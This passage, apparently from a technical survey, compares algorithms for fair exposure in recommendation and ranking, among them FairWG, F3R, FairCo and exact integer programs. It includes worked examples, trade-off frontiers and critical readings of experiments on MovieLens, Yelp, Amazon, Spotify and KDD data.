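### How FairWG fills a bundle

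FairWG puts the most relevant item in first, whatever its group. For each later slot, it adds the item that gives the highest total of

quality of the bundle with the item added + λ × (ρ − E)

Here E is the share of slots that the item's group received from all earlier users, so ρ − E is the group's shortfall so far. An item gets a bonus if its group is behind and a penalty if its group is ahead. The fairness weight λ scales both. Type limits work as they do in F3R.

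E is undefined for the first user because there are no earlier slots, and the simplest fix is to set every shortfall to zero. E also stays the same until the bundle is complete, so a group that is far behind gets the same large bonus for every slot and can take all the slots after the first. Updating the count after each pick would prevent this.

The table shows where FairWG settles after many pages of the running example. Quality is again the sum of the scores. The last column gives the expected quality of F3R when its ε gives B the same share as FairWG does.

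| λ | B's share | F | Quality, FairWG | Quality, F3R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 25% | 0.50 | 3.57 | 3.55 |
| 0.5 | 38% | 0.76 | 3.51 | 3.49 |
| 1 | 44% | 0.88 | 3.48 | 3.46 |
| 5 | 48.8% | 0.98 | 3.46 | 3.44 |

B never quite reaches its target, because its items get a bonus only while it is behind. To put a second B item on the page, the bonus has to lift an item scoring 0.78 above one scoring 0.90. With λ at 1, the bonus for B and the penalty for A add up to this 0.12 difference when B has 44% of the slots. If B's share rises above that, the next pages contain one B item instead of two, and its share falls again.

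The remaining shortfall therefore depends on both λ and the gap between the groups' scores. Operators rarely know that gap in advance, since it varies between users and, in a bundle, with the items already chosen. This is why Rio and colleagues say that finding a good λ takes trial and error. A value copied from another site is of little use, and changing the quality measure from a sum to an average would also change the λ needed.

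### Letting the system set the weight

AdaFairWG, a variant of FairWG, needs only a tolerance τ. After each user, it calculates F for the session so far and adjusts λ:

- If F is below 1 − τ, it doubles λ.
- If F is above 1 − τ/2, it halves λ.
- Otherwise, it leaves λ alone.

With a tolerance of 10%, the system's target range for F is 0.90 to 0.95. In the running example, a λ of 2 would keep F at 0.94.

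Rio and colleagues ran AdaFairWG for 500 users with tolerances of 5%, 10% and 20%. F settled just above the required level, which makes AdaFairWG much easier to use than FairWG with a fixed weight.

An operator should still put limits on λ, because F responds slowly late in a session. After 400 bundles of six items, one more bundle can change a group's share by at most a quarter of a percentage point. But λ doubles with every user, so it can become very large before F recovers, and the rule would then choose the next few bundles almost entirely for fairness. After a long run of good results, λ can instead become very small. Twenty halvings reduce it to about a millionth of its former value, and it takes twenty doublings to bring it back.

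### The exact program

To measure how much quality these shortcuts lose, Rio and colleagues also solved each user's problem exactly with an integer program. It has a yes-or-no variable for each candidate item and, to add up compatibility, another for each pair of items, which is "yes" only if both are in the bundle. The program finds the highest-quality bundle that has the right size, respects the type limits and keeps every group's total, including the new bundle, at or above ρ(1 − τ) of all the slots so far.

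The number of pairs grows quickly, from 1,225 in a pool of 50 candidates to 19,900 in a pool of 200. The problem is NP-hard, so no known method solves every large case quickly. The table gives the average time per user in seconds.

| Candidates | MovieLens | Yelp | Amazon |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.68 | 1.03 | 0.14 |
| 100 | 3.39 | 12.85 | 0.46 |
| 200 | 88.61 | 184.03 | 2.67 |

FairWG was as fast as F3R, taking less than 0.01 seconds per user even with 500 candidates.

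The exact program finds the best bundle for the current user without information about later users, and it has to satisfy the fairness condition after every user. A rule that let a group fall behind for a while could do better over the whole session, so Rio and colleagues go too far in calling the program's results the optimal sequence of bundles.

The program also found no solution in some cases, including on Amazon for tolerances below 20%. Rounding in the first bundle seems a better explanation for these failures than the one Rio and colleagues give, which is that they are linked to the harder datasets with type limits. Suppose four groups each have a target of 25%, the tolerance is 20% and the bundle has six items. Each group needs at least 6 × 0.25 × 0.8 = 1.2 items, which rounds up to two, so the four groups need eight items in total.

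Rio and colleagues tried three sets of targets on each of three datasets. With a fixed tolerance, the program failed in five of the nine cases. If the bundles had six items, this arithmetic correctly predicts all nine results, including a failure on MovieLens, which has no type limits. Starting with about twice the tolerance and tightening it during the session, as described earlier, gave a solution in all nine cases. An operator who sees such failures should loosen the tolerance for the first few users before looking for more items.

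### The experiments

Rio and colleagues built their tests from three sets of real ratings.

| | MovieLens | Yelp | Amazon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Items | 1,681 films | 2,833 restaurants, bars and similar businesses in Philadelphia | 1,290 phones and accessories |
| Users | 943 | 3,838 | 64,187 |
| Ratings per user | 106 | 40 | 1.2 |
| Groups | Films with more or fewer than 20,000 votes on the film site IMDb | Over 500 reviews, 100 to 500, under 100 | Brands from China, Japan, South Korea and the US |

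They used bundles of 6 and 12 items and averaged the results over five sessions, with five runs of F3R per session. They measured quality relative to the best valid bundle the exact program could build from the same pool without any fairness condition.

Making a bundle fairer can lower its quality mainly by making its items less compatible. In one film bundle, the exact program included less popular films by replacing *Hamlet* and *Good Will Hunting* with *A Time to Kill* and *Some Folks Call It a Sling Blade*. Average relevance fell only from 0.90 to 0.88, but compatibility, or how well the films go together, fell from 0.92 to 0.84. With compatibility weighted at one third, overall quality fell by about 4%, and two thirds of that loss came from lower compatibility, which relevance scores don't measure.

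When the exact program found a solution, it usually balanced fairness and quality better than the other methods did with the same pool of candidates. It also gained the most from larger pools. Going from 50 to 200 candidates on MovieLens raised its quality by 14% but F3R's by only 2.6%, probably because a rule that picks one item at a time misses many good combinations.

The exact program is too slow for large pools, so Rio and colleagues also ran it on 50 candidates and compared the results with those of F3R and FairWG on 500. In this comparison, the three methods' results were very close, and FairWG was sometimes better than the exact program at high levels of fairness. Rio and colleagues describe the running times as comparable, although the exact program still took roughly a hundred times as long.

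F3R gave lower quality than FairWG at most levels of fairness, but its parameter is easier to set. An operator can set ε to the shortfall they will tolerate, whereas they can't tell from λ what shortfall FairWG will produce.

These results are good evidence about how the algorithms compare on the quality formula, but weak evidence about what users would prefer. The ratings are real, but Rio and colleagues constructed the groups, the compatibility scores and the sessions. No user saw the bundles, which were scored with the same formula the algorithms were designed to maximise. The relevance scores on Amazon are especially doubtful, because a model can learn little about anyone's taste from 1.2 ratings per user.

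### Why FairWG does better

FairWG probably gains most from its timing in choosing when to give each group a slot. Suppose a page has one slot left, and group A's best item scores 0.90 for everyone. Group B's best item scores 0.88 for half of the users and 0.80 for the other half. Group B should get half of these slots.

Group sampling gives B the slot half the time for both kinds of user. The average quality loss is 0.01 for the first kind and 0.05 for the second, or 0.03 overall. FairWG can instead give B the slot only when the user likes B's item almost as much as the alternative. B still gets close to half the slots, and the average loss falls to about 0.01. F3R cannot do this because it draws the group without using the scores.

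In *Recommender Systems as Control Systems*, De Pasquale, Dean and Frasca (2026) make the same argument for targets set over a period of time. A news site may have more sports readers at weekends and more political readers around elections. If the site counts exposure over the whole period, it can show each group's articles when readers want them, often without reducing relevance.

Rio and colleagues do not test this explanation, and other differences between the rules could also contribute to FairWG's advantage. FairWG avoids the uneven pages that random draws produce. In the running example, where all users are the same and timing cannot help, this alone makes its quality about 0.5% higher than F3R's. The random draws also lower F3R's fairness score in short sessions, so F3R looks worse on a chart of fairness against quality even if its bundles are just as good. Running both rules on users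 with identical scores would show how much of FairWG's advantage remains without timing.

The same timing can hurt producers. FairWG has no equivalent of F3R's floor on expected shares, so a group may get no exposure to users who prefer its rivals and make up its share with other users. That is probably what everyone wants on a film site, but a seller of phone cases could end up appearing mostly in searches where people rarely buy. Checking exposure by type of search therefore matters more with FairWG than with F3R, and keeping a separate count for each type would reduce the problem.

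### Feedback controllers

FairWG resembles a proportional controller, an engineering device that corrects in proportion to the current error. Morik, Singh and colleagues (2020) used one for ranking five years earlier in *Controlling Fairness and Bias in Dynamic Learning-to-Rank*. Their method, FairCo, sorts items by relevance plus λ times an error term. The error is zero for the group with the most exposure relative to its merit. For any other group, it is the gap in exposure relative to merit between that group and the leading one, multiplied by the number of users so far.

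Because of that multiplication, FairCo responds to the accumulated shortfall, which keeps growing until the system corrects it, whereas FairWG responds to the average shortfall and can leave a group six percentage points behind for ever.

In the running example, suppose each B item gets a bonus of 0.01 for every slot by which B trails A in total. After a few pages, B trails by 12 to 14 slots. The bonus is then large enough to put two B items on every page, so the gap stops growing. B has about 48% of the slots after 100 pages and 49.8% after 1,000.

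Morik and colleagues prove that the average gap shrinks in proportion to one over the number of users. Relevance scores lie between 0 and 1, so once λ times the accumulated gap exceeds 1, the bonus outweighs any difference in relevance, and every item in the group that is behind ranks above every item in the group that is ahead. The accumulated gap therefore stays bounded, and the average falls towards zero as the number of users grows. The proof assumes that giving a group the top places is enough to reduce its shortfall, which may fail if the group has too few items. The proof holds for any fixed positive merits, so an operator could choose values that produce contractual or legal targets.

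FairCo also learns relevance from clicks while it runs, correcting for position bias. Morik and colleagues tested it on simulated readers of left- and right-leaning news articles and on films from five production companies. FairCo greatly reduced unfairness with a small loss of ranking quality. They compared it with a slower method, a linear program that computed the best random ranking for every user, and found no evidence that the linear program was better. They kept λ at 0.01 in most of their tests and warn that higher values can make the rankings swing back and forth.

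*Fast online ranking with fairness of exposure* (2022) criticises FairCo for giving fairness more and more weight over time, so that an operator cannot set a lasting balance between fairness and quality. FairCo also offers no guarantee about the quality users receive. In simulations on music data, the paper's own method settled at the chosen balance, while FairCo went on reducing unfairness. FairCo's behaviour suits an operator who has a contract to fulfil and wants the shortfall to vanish, but one who only wants more variety may prefer a fixed balance.

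The weighted bonus also has a theoretical basis. De Pasquale and colleagues start from the problem of maximising relevance while giving each group a minimum amount of exposure. A standard method adds a bonus to the scores of each group's items and raises it while the group is behind. With a simple rule for updating the bonus, this method becomes a proportional controller. De Pasquale and colleagues' version compares each group's exposure with a steady pace towards its final target and gives a bonus only to groups that are behind that pace.

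### A newer controller that uses uncertainty

Chinta, Vinh Tran and Katukuri (2026), in *FARE*, describe a controller developed at JPMorganChase for ordering blocks of content such as financial offers. Like Rio and colleagues, they let the operator set the target shares, but they count only the top position. The simplest version adds the following correction to each predicted click rate:

α × shortfall × uncertainty of the prediction ÷ time remaining

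The constant α plays the role of λ. Groups with uncertain predictions move further, on the assumption that mistakes about them do less harm. Corrections also grow as the deadline approaches. The published formula measures the remaining time in individual page views. With 100,000 views and α at 2, the correction would be negligible until almost the end, so a programmer should probably use the fraction of the session remaining instead.

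Chinta and colleagues compared this correction with two cruder rules in a simulation with five groups and equal targets. The second column is the sum of the five groups' distances from their targets, in percentage points.

| Rule | Total distance from targets | Estimated loss of engagement |
|---|---|---|
| No fairness correction | 24.7 | 0% |
| Always put the group furthest behind on top | 0.0 | 11.7% |
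| Move groups over their quota to the bottom | 7.3 | 9.9% |
| Proportional correction | 2.4 | 2.6% |

The proportional correction came much closer to the targets than the quota did and lost about a quarter as much engagement. This fits the idea that a rule should relax its fairness correction when a fair choice would lose a lot of engagement. It does not show that accounting for uncertainty helps, because the quota rule both ignores uncertainty and makes abrupt corrections. The engagement losses are also model estimates, and Chinta and colleagues did not test their method against FairCo.

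When they added a second, heavily weighted bonus for variety, the total distance from the targets rose from 2.4 points to 63.2, far worse than with no correction. Compatibility might similarly overwhelm the fairness bonus when FairWG is used on bundles, so an operator who changes γ should test λ again.

How the methods compare can also change from site to site. *The Attention Market* (Xu, Mo and colleagues, 2026) tested existing online methods in more than 20 settings, using seven datasets and three underlying recommenders, and found that their relative performance varied widely. FairWG's lead on three datasets is a good reason to try it first, but an operator should check that the lead holds on the site's own past requests.

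### Which rule to use

F3R needs no record of past exposure, a practical advantage that the experiments do not measure. FairWG and the controllers need an up-to-date exposure count for every group, shared by all the servers that build pages. If the count lags, the servers will correct the same shortfall on many pages at once and overshoot.

| Situation | Suitable rule | What to watch |
|---|---|---|
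| A busy site with targets for the whole session | AdaFairWG, with limits on λ | Exposure in each main type of search |
| Each group needs a minimum expected share for every user or type of search | F3R, with ε equal to τ | Groups running out of items |
| No reliable shared count of past exposure | F3R | Chance shortfalls for small groups |
| The operator wants a steady balance and has no exact target to meet | FairWG, with λ tuned on past requests | Changes in scores or in γ |
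| The shortfall must shrink towards zero over a long period | A controller such as FairCo | Falling quality and swings between groups |
| A small pool and no need for an instant answer, such as a weekly email | The exact program | Rounding in the first few bundles |
| A single shortlist that must include each group | A running quota or limits on every list | Position within the list |

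## Testing whether a better trade-off exists

In experiments by Rio and colleagues, F3R usually gave lower-quality bundles than FairWG at the same level of fairness. An operator who runs F3R may therefore want to know how much quality the mixing wastes. They can measure this by comparing F3R with the trade-off frontier, the best quality any method can reach at each level of fairness.

### Four ways to average one item from B

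In the running example, F3R with ε at 0.5 gives B an average of one slot out of four. Other methods reach the same average with different pages.

| Method | Items from B on a page | Expected quality | Lost compared with the best |
|---|---|---|---|
| One item from B on every page | 1 | 3.570 | none |
| F3R, with a coin for each slot | 0 to 4 | 3.555 | 0.015 |
| A coin for each page: greedy page or a page with two items from B | 0 or 2 | 3.550 | 0.020 |
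| A coin for each page: greedy page or pure group sampling | 0 to 4 | 3.540 | 0.030 |

The greedy page has a quality of 3.65, so giving B this much exposure lowers quality by at least 0.08. F3R lowers it by 0.095, about a fifth more than necessary.

The waste comes from diminishing returns within each group. The first item from B lowers the page's quality by 0.08, and the second lowers it by another 0.12. Alternating between a page with no items from B and a page with two therefore lowers quality by 0.10 on average, which is 0.02 more than always showing one.

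The quality that mixing wastes depends on how steeply scores fall within each group, not on the gap between the groups. If all of A's items scored 0.91 and all of B's scored 0.77, every method in the table would give 3.50. If A's items scored 0.95, 0.85, 0.75 and 0.65 and B's scored 0.60, 0.50, 0.40 and 0.30, the best method would give 3.15 and F3R would give 3.075, so F3R would waste 2.4% of the quality instead of 0.4%.

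Some targets require random choice, such as an average of 1.5 items from B per page, which no single page can deliver. The best method for this target chooses with equal probability between a page with one item from B and a page with two, giving an expected quality of 3.51. The frontier in this example is therefore made of straight lines that meet at a corner at each whole number of B items. Choosing at random between the greedy page and the page with two items from B falls below the frontier because it skips the corner between them. FairWG stays on the frontier here because, once it settles, the number of B items on its pages never varies by more than one.

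### What mixing guarantees

*Fairness in Ranking under Uncertainty* gives a general theory of such mixtures. Its measure, φ-fairness, requires a ranking rule to give each item a chance of a top-k place that is at least φ times the probability that the item is among the k best, given the uncertainty about its merit. This requirement doesn't depend on group shares, so a fully fair rule (φ = 1) can still leave a group far below its exposure target if the group's items seem unlikely to be among the best.

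The paper's mixing lemma covers any two rules. Suppose one is φ₁-fair with quality Q₁, the other is φ₂-fair with quality Q₂, and the system uses the first with probability q. Then

quality of the mixture = qQ₁ + (1 − q)Q₂

fairness of the mixture ≥ qφ₁ + (1 − q)φ₂

Both lines hold because an item's chance of getting any position under the mixture is the average of its chances under the two rules. Quality is a weighted sum of those chances, so the mixture's quality is exactly the average of the two rules' qualities. For fairness, each rule gives the item at least that rule's φ times the chance the item deserves, so the mixture gives it at least the average φ times that chance.

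No rule can beat the mixture at either end. At one end, the mixture sorts by expected merit, which gives the highest possible quality. At the other, it is fully fair, and all fully fair rules give the same quality. This is because the chances of appearing in the top k add up to k across all items, and so do the chances of belonging there. If no item's chance of appearing is lower than its chance of belonging, then none can be higher either. Since this holds for every k, it fixes each item's chance of every position.

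Between the two ends of the parameter's range, the mixture is usually not the best rule. In the paper's example, candidate X has a known merit of 1, while Y and Z each have a merit of 1 or 0 with equal probability. Only the first two places count, and they count equally. Any rule that always puts X in the top two reaches the maximum expected quality of 1.5. If sorting breaks the tie between Y and Z the same way every time, one of them never reaches the top two, and the rule is 0-fair.

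A better rule puts X first 58% of the time, which is X's true chance of being the best, and second otherwise. It gives the other top-two place to Y or Z with equal probability. Y and Z are each in the top two 50% of the time but deserve to be there 54% of the time, so the rule is 0.92-fair with no loss of quality.

| φ | Quality, mixing a fixed sorted list with the fully fair rule | Best possible quality |
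|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.500 | 1.500 |
| 0.5 | 1.479 | 1.500 |
| 0.9 | 1.463 | 1.500 |
| 0.95 | 1.460 | 1.485 |
| 1 | 1.458 | 1.458 |

At φ = 0.9, the mixture loses 90% as much quality as full fairness does, although a better rule would lose none.

A linear program finds the best rule for any φ. Linear programming is a standard method for choosing quantities when the goal and all the limits are weighted sums. Here the quantities are each item's chance of each position. The program maximises the sum of the expected merit in each position times that position's weight, while ensuring that every item is φ-fair, every item has one position and every position has one item. It also requires each item's chance of belonging in the top k, which the system can estimate by sampling merits many times. According to the paper, standard solvers can handle several hundred items.

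### A film simulation and a conference

Singh, Kempe and Joachims tested both approaches on 100,000 film ratings. They defined a film's merit as its average rating across all users, then hid 90% of the ratings to make that merit uncertain. They ranked 40 random films from one genre and averaged the results over 20 runs. Full fairness lowered NDCG, a position-weighted measure of quality with a maximum of 1, by less than one percentage point. In the most extreme variations they tried, the drop was 2%.

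The linear program did better than mixing, especially at high values of φ. But since full fairness reduced quality by less than a point, mixing could lose only part of a point relative to the linear program. The paper does not establish how large this loss could be in the worst case.

The second test used real people at the 2020 KDD conference on data mining, which took place online. A website recommended papers from the conference and randomly assigned each participant to a sorted list or to the fully fair rule, which sorts by sampled merits. The system treated a paper with low scores for everyone as uncertain instead of irrelevant, on the grounds that reviewers had accepted it and somebody must want to read it.

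| | Sorted list | Fully fair rule |
|---|---|---|
| Users who visited | 213 | 248 |
| Gini coefficient of exposure | 0.330 | 0.300 |
| Pages viewed per user | 10.81 | 10.80 |
| Abstracts read per user | 3.72 | 2.68 |
| Papers added to calendar per user | 1.44 | 0.85 |
| PDFs read per user | 0.53 | 0.53 |
| Bookmarks per user | 0.32 | 0.61 |

The fair rule roughly halved the number of papers in the lowest tier of exposure. None of the differences in user activity was statistically significant, but this is only weak evidence that fairness did not harm users. Users of the fair rule read 28% fewer abstracts and added 41% fewer papers to their calendars, and a study this small could easily miss a real loss. The study also did not test a mixture or the linear program, so it cannot show whether users would notice the difference between them.

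### Turning probabilities into rankings

Singh and Joachims had already used a linear program of this kind for group exposure. It finds the table of probabilities, with a row for each item and a column for each position, that maximises the sum of probability × score × position weight. Every row and column must add up to 1. Any fairness rule that constrains a weighted sum of the probabilities can be added as a further condition. For an operator's own target, the group's expected position weights would have to add up to ρ times the total weight.

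The system has to turn the table of probabilities into rankings that a website can display. Suppose the program returns this table for three items.

| | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0 |
| Y | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Z | 0 | 0.3 | 0.7 |

The method, called Birkhoff–von Neumann decomposition, works as follows.

1. Find a ranking that uses only positive entries, such as X, Y, Z.
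2. Give it a probability equal to the smallest entry it uses, here 0.3.
3. Subtract that amount from each entry the ranking used, which reduces at least one of them to zero.
4. Repeat until nothing is left.

The next ranking is Y, X, Z, with probability 0.4, and the last is X, Z, Y, with probability 0.3. For each request, the system draws one of the three rankings with these probabilities. Singh and Joachims suggest tying the draw to the user's identity, so that someone who repeats a search sees the same order.

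In their example of six job applicants, no single ranking gives men and women exactly equal exposure, because whichever group has the top place gets at least 52.7% of the exposure, even if its other two members come last. Their program's solution for equal exposure is a mix of two rankings.

As with group sampling, the result is fair only on average. The program is also slow for long lists. With N items, it must choose N² probabilities, and the decomposition can produce up to (N − 1)² + 1 rankings, or 9,802 for a list of 100. *Introducing the Expohedron for Efficient Pareto-optimal Fairness-Utility Amortizations in Repeated Rankings* (Kletti, Renders and Loiseau, 2022) gives a running time proportional to N⁵, so doubling the length of the list makes the program take about 32 times as long.

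### A faster method based on geometry

Kletti and colleagues avoid the table by working directly with the exposure each item receives. With two items and position weights of 1 and 0.63, the two possible rankings give exposures of (1, 0.63) and (0.63, 1). Every mixture of these rankings lies on the line between those two points. With three items, the six possible rankings are the corners of a hexagon, and every mixture lies within it. The shape for N items is called the expohedron.

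For a list of N items, any point in this shape can be made by mixing at most N rankings. It is also easy to check whether a set of exposure targets is possible. The targets must add up to the total of the position weights, and for every k, the k smallest targets must add up to at least the sum of the k smallest weights. With weights of 1, 0.63 and 0.50, no item can receive less than 0.50, and no two items can receive less than 1.13 between them.

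The method finds the whole frontier in time proportional to N² log N, whereas one run of the linear program finds a single point. Kletti and colleagues also replace the random draw with a fixed schedule that spreads the rankings evenly, which reduces the chance variation in each item's exposure. In the three-item example, ten requests would use the first ranking three times, the second four times and the third three times. The method assumes that exposure depends only on position and that users repeat the same search many times.

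This version sets targets for individual items. *Towards Efficient Pareto-optimal Utility-Fairness between Groups in Repeated Rankings* (Mai and Hoang, 2024) extends it to groups. The method starts at the best point that meets the group targets exactly. It then moves in the direction that gains the most quality per unit of unfairness, turning each time it reaches the edge of the shape, until it arrives at the sorted list. The path is a chain of straight segments, like the frontier in the running example.

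Nobody knows in advance how many segments the path will have, and the exact version became slow even on small problems. Mai and Hoang therefore approximate the path with arcs on a sphere. On two search datasets, the fastest version of the approximation took between an eighth and a quarter of the time that a standard solver needed for 20 points on the frontier. Splitting the result into rankings was 32 times faster than Birkhoff–von Neumann decomposition on one dataset and 55 times faster on the other.

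### Choosing what to mix

These decompositions show that fixed rankings, mixed in the right proportions, can reach every point on the frontier. A mixture loses quality unnecessarily when it combines the wrong rankings. In *First-See-Then-Design*, Gupta, Kalampalikis and colleagues (2026) reach a similar conclusion about yes-or-no decisions such as lending. They compare deterministic policies, which always treat the same applicant the same way, with policies that make some decisions at random. If the lender flips a coin to choose between two policies before the applicant arrives, its expected profit is the average of the two profits. The fairness of the mixture is at least the average of the two fairness scores, provided that the fairness measure is concave. Mixtures can therefore fill gaps between the deterministic policies.

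Gupta and colleagues say in their proof that joining the best deterministic policies with straight lines gives the exact frontier for random policies. But their own inequality allows mixtures to do better, as the job applicants show. The order man, woman, woman, woman, man, man gives the men 52.7% of the exposure. The order woman, man, man, man, woman, woman gives the women 52.7%. The second order is just as uneven and has slightly lower quality, so an operator comparing single rankings would discard it. Yet choosing between the two with a fair coin gives each group exactly half the exposure on average and loses only 0.45% of the sorted list's quality. An operator should therefore compare rankings by the exposure each group receives, because two rankings with the same unfairness score can favor different groups.

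### Where separate scores fall short

Most ranking systems give each item a score and sort. Singh, Kash and Ohannessian (2026) prove in *Scoring Is Not Enough* that this can miss the frontier, even when the system knows every item's true relevance and group and adds randomness to the scores. Their result is compatible with the success of mixtures because they require each item to be scored separately, without looking at the rest of the list, and they measure unfairness within each list before averaging.

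Suppose a list has one item from group A and two from group B, all equally relevant, with position weights of 1, 0.63 and 0.50. Every order has the same quality, so the orders can differ only in fairness. The table shows the gap between the two groups' average weights.

| Order | Gap |
|---|---|
| A, B, B | 0.43 |
| B, A, B | 0.12 |
| B, B, A | 0.32 |

The middle order is the fairest. A fixed score for each type of item can never produce it, because both B items get the same score and end up together. Random scores can produce it at most half the time, because if each B item independently has a chance p of scoring above A's item, the chance that exactly one does is 2p(1 − p). Even with the best p for this list, the average gap is 0.24, twice as large as necessary.

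If fairness means average exposure over many requests, the problem disappears in this example. Drawing all three scores from the same distribution gives every item the same expected exposure, and the gaps in individual lists cancel out. The results on mixtures use averages of this kind, which explains most of the apparent conflict. The rest arises because a mixture can use different rankings for different lists, while a scoring rule treats an item the same way whatever else is in the list. Singh and colleagues also report that scoring can fall short when fairness covers many searches together.

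They compared scoring with two methods that look at the list as a whole. Greedy selection fills each position with the best remaining item from whichever group gives the better balance of quality and fairness so far. Beam search does the same but keeps several partial lists, four in their best results, so an early choice is less likely to rule out a better ending. On artificial lists of eight items, short enough to check all 40,320 orders, a trained random scoring model did no better than the best fixed scores, and both fell well short of the frontier. Greedy selection came close when quality had more than half the weight, and beam search stayed close at more settings. Greedy selection and beam search suit an operator who must make each list fair, such as a recruiter drawing up a shortlist.

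### Measuring the waste on a real site

If the operator counts exposure over a whole session, scores are good enough for a simple test. Adding a fixed bonus to every item in an under-exposed group and then sorting gives the highest total of quality plus bonuses. No other set of lists with the same exposure for that group can have higher quality, because its bonuses would add up to the same amount. In the running example, a bonus of 0.10 lifts B's best item above A's fourth but leaves B's second below A's third. Every page then has one item from B and a quality of 3.57.

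The operator can run the test on past requests:

1. Add a fixed bonus to the group's scores, build the lists and record the group's share of exposure and the average quality.
2. Repeat with a range of bonuses and join the results with straight lines to draw the frontier.
3. Run F3R on the same requests and compare its quality with the frontier at the same share.

With more than two groups, each group needs its own bonus. The test assumes that quality is a sum of scores, so it does not apply directly to bundles. For bundles, the operator would need the exact integer program.

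The frontier from this test can include gains from timing, like FairWG's, as well as gains from avoiding uneven pages. An operator who chose F3R to guarantee a minimum share in every type of search should run the test separately for each type. Otherwise, some of the apparent waste will be necessary to meet that guarantee.

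## Measuring the cost in relevance

Comparing F3R with the frontier shows how much quality it wastes relative to the best possible method. An operator also needs to know how much relevance users lose compared with the greedy rule, and whether the relevance scores measure that loss reliably.

### Drawing the trade-off curve

An operator can estimate the cost from past requests:

1. Choose parameter values that cover the whole range, such as ε = 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1.
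2. Build lists for the same requests at each value, and repeat with several random seeds, the starting numbers that determine a program's random draws.
3. For each run, calculate relative quality and the fairness score F, then average each of them across the runs.
4. Plot quality against fairness, with one curve for each method.

*Joint Multisided Exposure Fairness for Recommendation* (2022) runs a sweep of this kind on film ratings. Its parameter ranges from 1/8, where rankings stay close to the sorted list, to 8, where they are almost random. Including both extremes also helps catch programming errors. In the running example, F3R with ε set to 1 must reproduce the greedy page exactly.

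In step 3, if the operator averages the groups' shares over all the runs before calculating F, the result will be too high, because runs where a group gets too many slots offset runs where it gets too few. With two equal groups and 300 slots, pure group sampling would seem to have an F close to 1, although a typical session scores about 0.95.

Methods should be compared at the same level of fairness, because the same parameter value can produce different levels of fairness in different methods. The operator can also fix the loss of quality and see which method is fairest, as *FAIRGate* (2026) does by comparing re-ranking methods under the same utility budget. In the running example, if quality may fall by at most 1%, F3R can give group B 10.6% of the slots, while the best possible method can give it 11.4%.

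Measuring a difference this small takes a lot of data. With ε at 0.5, the quality of a single page typically differs from the average by about 0.10, so an average over 100 pages has a margin of error of about 0.019, which is more than the 0.015 that F3R wastes at this setting. Reducing the margin to 0.005 takes about 1,450 pages. Extra seeds only average out the randomness of the draws, so the operator should also repeat the test on different samples of users.

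### How the scores favour the greedy rule

If quality is the sum of the relevance scores, no method can beat the greedy rule, which picks the items with the highest scores. Fairness will therefore appear to lower quality even if users prefer the fairer lists. The bundle results of Rio and colleagues have the same weakness.

Suppose the model in the running example underestimates the relevance of every item in B by the same amount. The table gives the true quality of the greedy page and of pure group sampling with two targets for B.

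| B's scores are too low by | Greedy rule | Target of one sixth for B | Target of one half for B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.65 | 3.59 | 3.43 |
| 0.05 | 3.65 | 3.62 | 3.53 |
| 0.10 | 3.65 | 3.66 | 3.63 |
| 0.15 | 3.65 | 3.69 | 3.73 |

An operator who relies on the model's scores would calculate the same loss of relevance in every row, 1.6% for the smaller target and 6% for the larger one, even though both targets improve the page in the last row.

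To avoid this problem, the operator needs a measure of quality that the ranking system did not use. One option is to hide some ratings from the model and use them to score the lists. But people mostly rate items that an earlier system showed them, so hidden ratings tend to favour popular items. Clicks and purchases have a similar problem unless the operator corrects for position. A live experiment that randomly assigns users to different rules is more reliable, but it takes longer and may give some users worse lists.

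A relevance measure can also favour fair lists because of how it is defined. Gao and Shah, for example, measured their gains in relevance with a score that rewards a variety of topics.

### Listener satisfaction on Spotify

In *Towards a Fair Marketplace*, Mehrotra, McInerney and colleagues (2018) estimated how satisfied Spotify listeners would be with fairer recommendations. According to the survey *Fairness in Ranking*, the data covered 400,000 users, 49,000 artists and 5,000 playlists.

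The estimates came from records of playlists that the system had chosen at random with known probabilities. To evaluate a new policy, the researchers kept only the cases where the policy would have chosen the same playlist, and divided each listener's satisfaction by the probability of that choice. A satisfied listener who had a 1 in 100 chance of getting the playlist therefore counts 100 times. This method gives the right answer on average without relying on relevance scores, but rare choices make its estimates noisy.

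Mehrotra and colleagues sorted artists into bins by popularity and scored a playlist's fairness by taking the square root of the number of artists from each bin and adding the results. A playlist with nine artists from one bin scores 3, while one with three artists from each of three bins scores about 5.2. This rewards an even spread, but the operator cannot set a separate target for each bin.

They compared three main ways to combine fairness with relevance:

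- **Weighted:** choose the playlist with the highest value of (1 − β) × relevance + β × fairness.
- **Probabilistic:** choose the fairest playlist with probability β, and the most relevant one otherwise.
- **Guaranteed relevance:** choose the fairest playlist whose relevance is at least β.

The probabilistic policy resembles F3R, with β corresponding to 1 − ε. But it makes one random choice per playlist instead of one per slot, and its fair option does not draw groups at random.

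Choosing playlists for fairness alone lowered satisfaction by 35% compared with choosing for relevance alone. Satisfaction did not fall significantly until the weight on fairness exceeded 20%. Mehrotra and colleagues concluded that their policies made recommendations much fairer to artists "without noticeable decline in user satisfaction".

That conclusion is more convincing for the weighted policy than for the probabilistic one. The weighted policy can pick playlists that are both fair and relevant, so a small weight on fairness may reduce satisfaction very little. The probabilistic policy picks either the most relevant playlist or the fairest one, so its expected satisfaction falls linearly as β rises. With β at 20%, it should lose a fifth of 35%, or 7%. If the estimates showed no significant loss for this policy, they were probably too noisy to detect it.

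At the same values of β, the guaranteed-relevance policy gave the highest satisfaction but was the least fair. This comparison is a weak basis for judging which policy is better, because raising β makes the other two policies fairer but makes this one more relevant.

Policies that accounted for each listener's tolerance for less familiar music did better than those that treated everyone alike, keeping fairness relatively high while raising overall satisfaction. Like FairWG, they could promote less popular artists where doing so reduced relevance the least.

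In a smaller study of 40 listeners, Ungruh (2024) tested ways of reducing popularity bias and found that promoting under-represented music did not lower their reported satisfaction. With so few participants, the study could easily have missed a modest decline.

### When fairness costs nothing

Greenwood and colleagues found that under some conditions, producers can be guaranteed a minimum amount of exposure without making users worse off. Seputis, Timans and Verma (2026) illustrate this in *Equity by Design* with an example in which 1,000 listeners each get one song, and ten artists must each reach at least 100 listeners. Everyone can have their favourite artist only if each artist is the favourite of exactly 100 people. Having many more listeners than artists is not enough, and Seputis and colleagues later attribute fairness without a loss to users to diverse preferences.

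Experiments on film ratings, Amazon reviews and simulated data tested how guaranteeing items a minimum exposure affects relevance when each user sees one, five or ten items. A parameter γ set each item's minimum exposure as a fraction of the highest minimum that every item could receive at once. With one item per user, raising γ from 0 to 1 had almost no effect on average relevance. With ten items, it lowered relevance by 15–25%.

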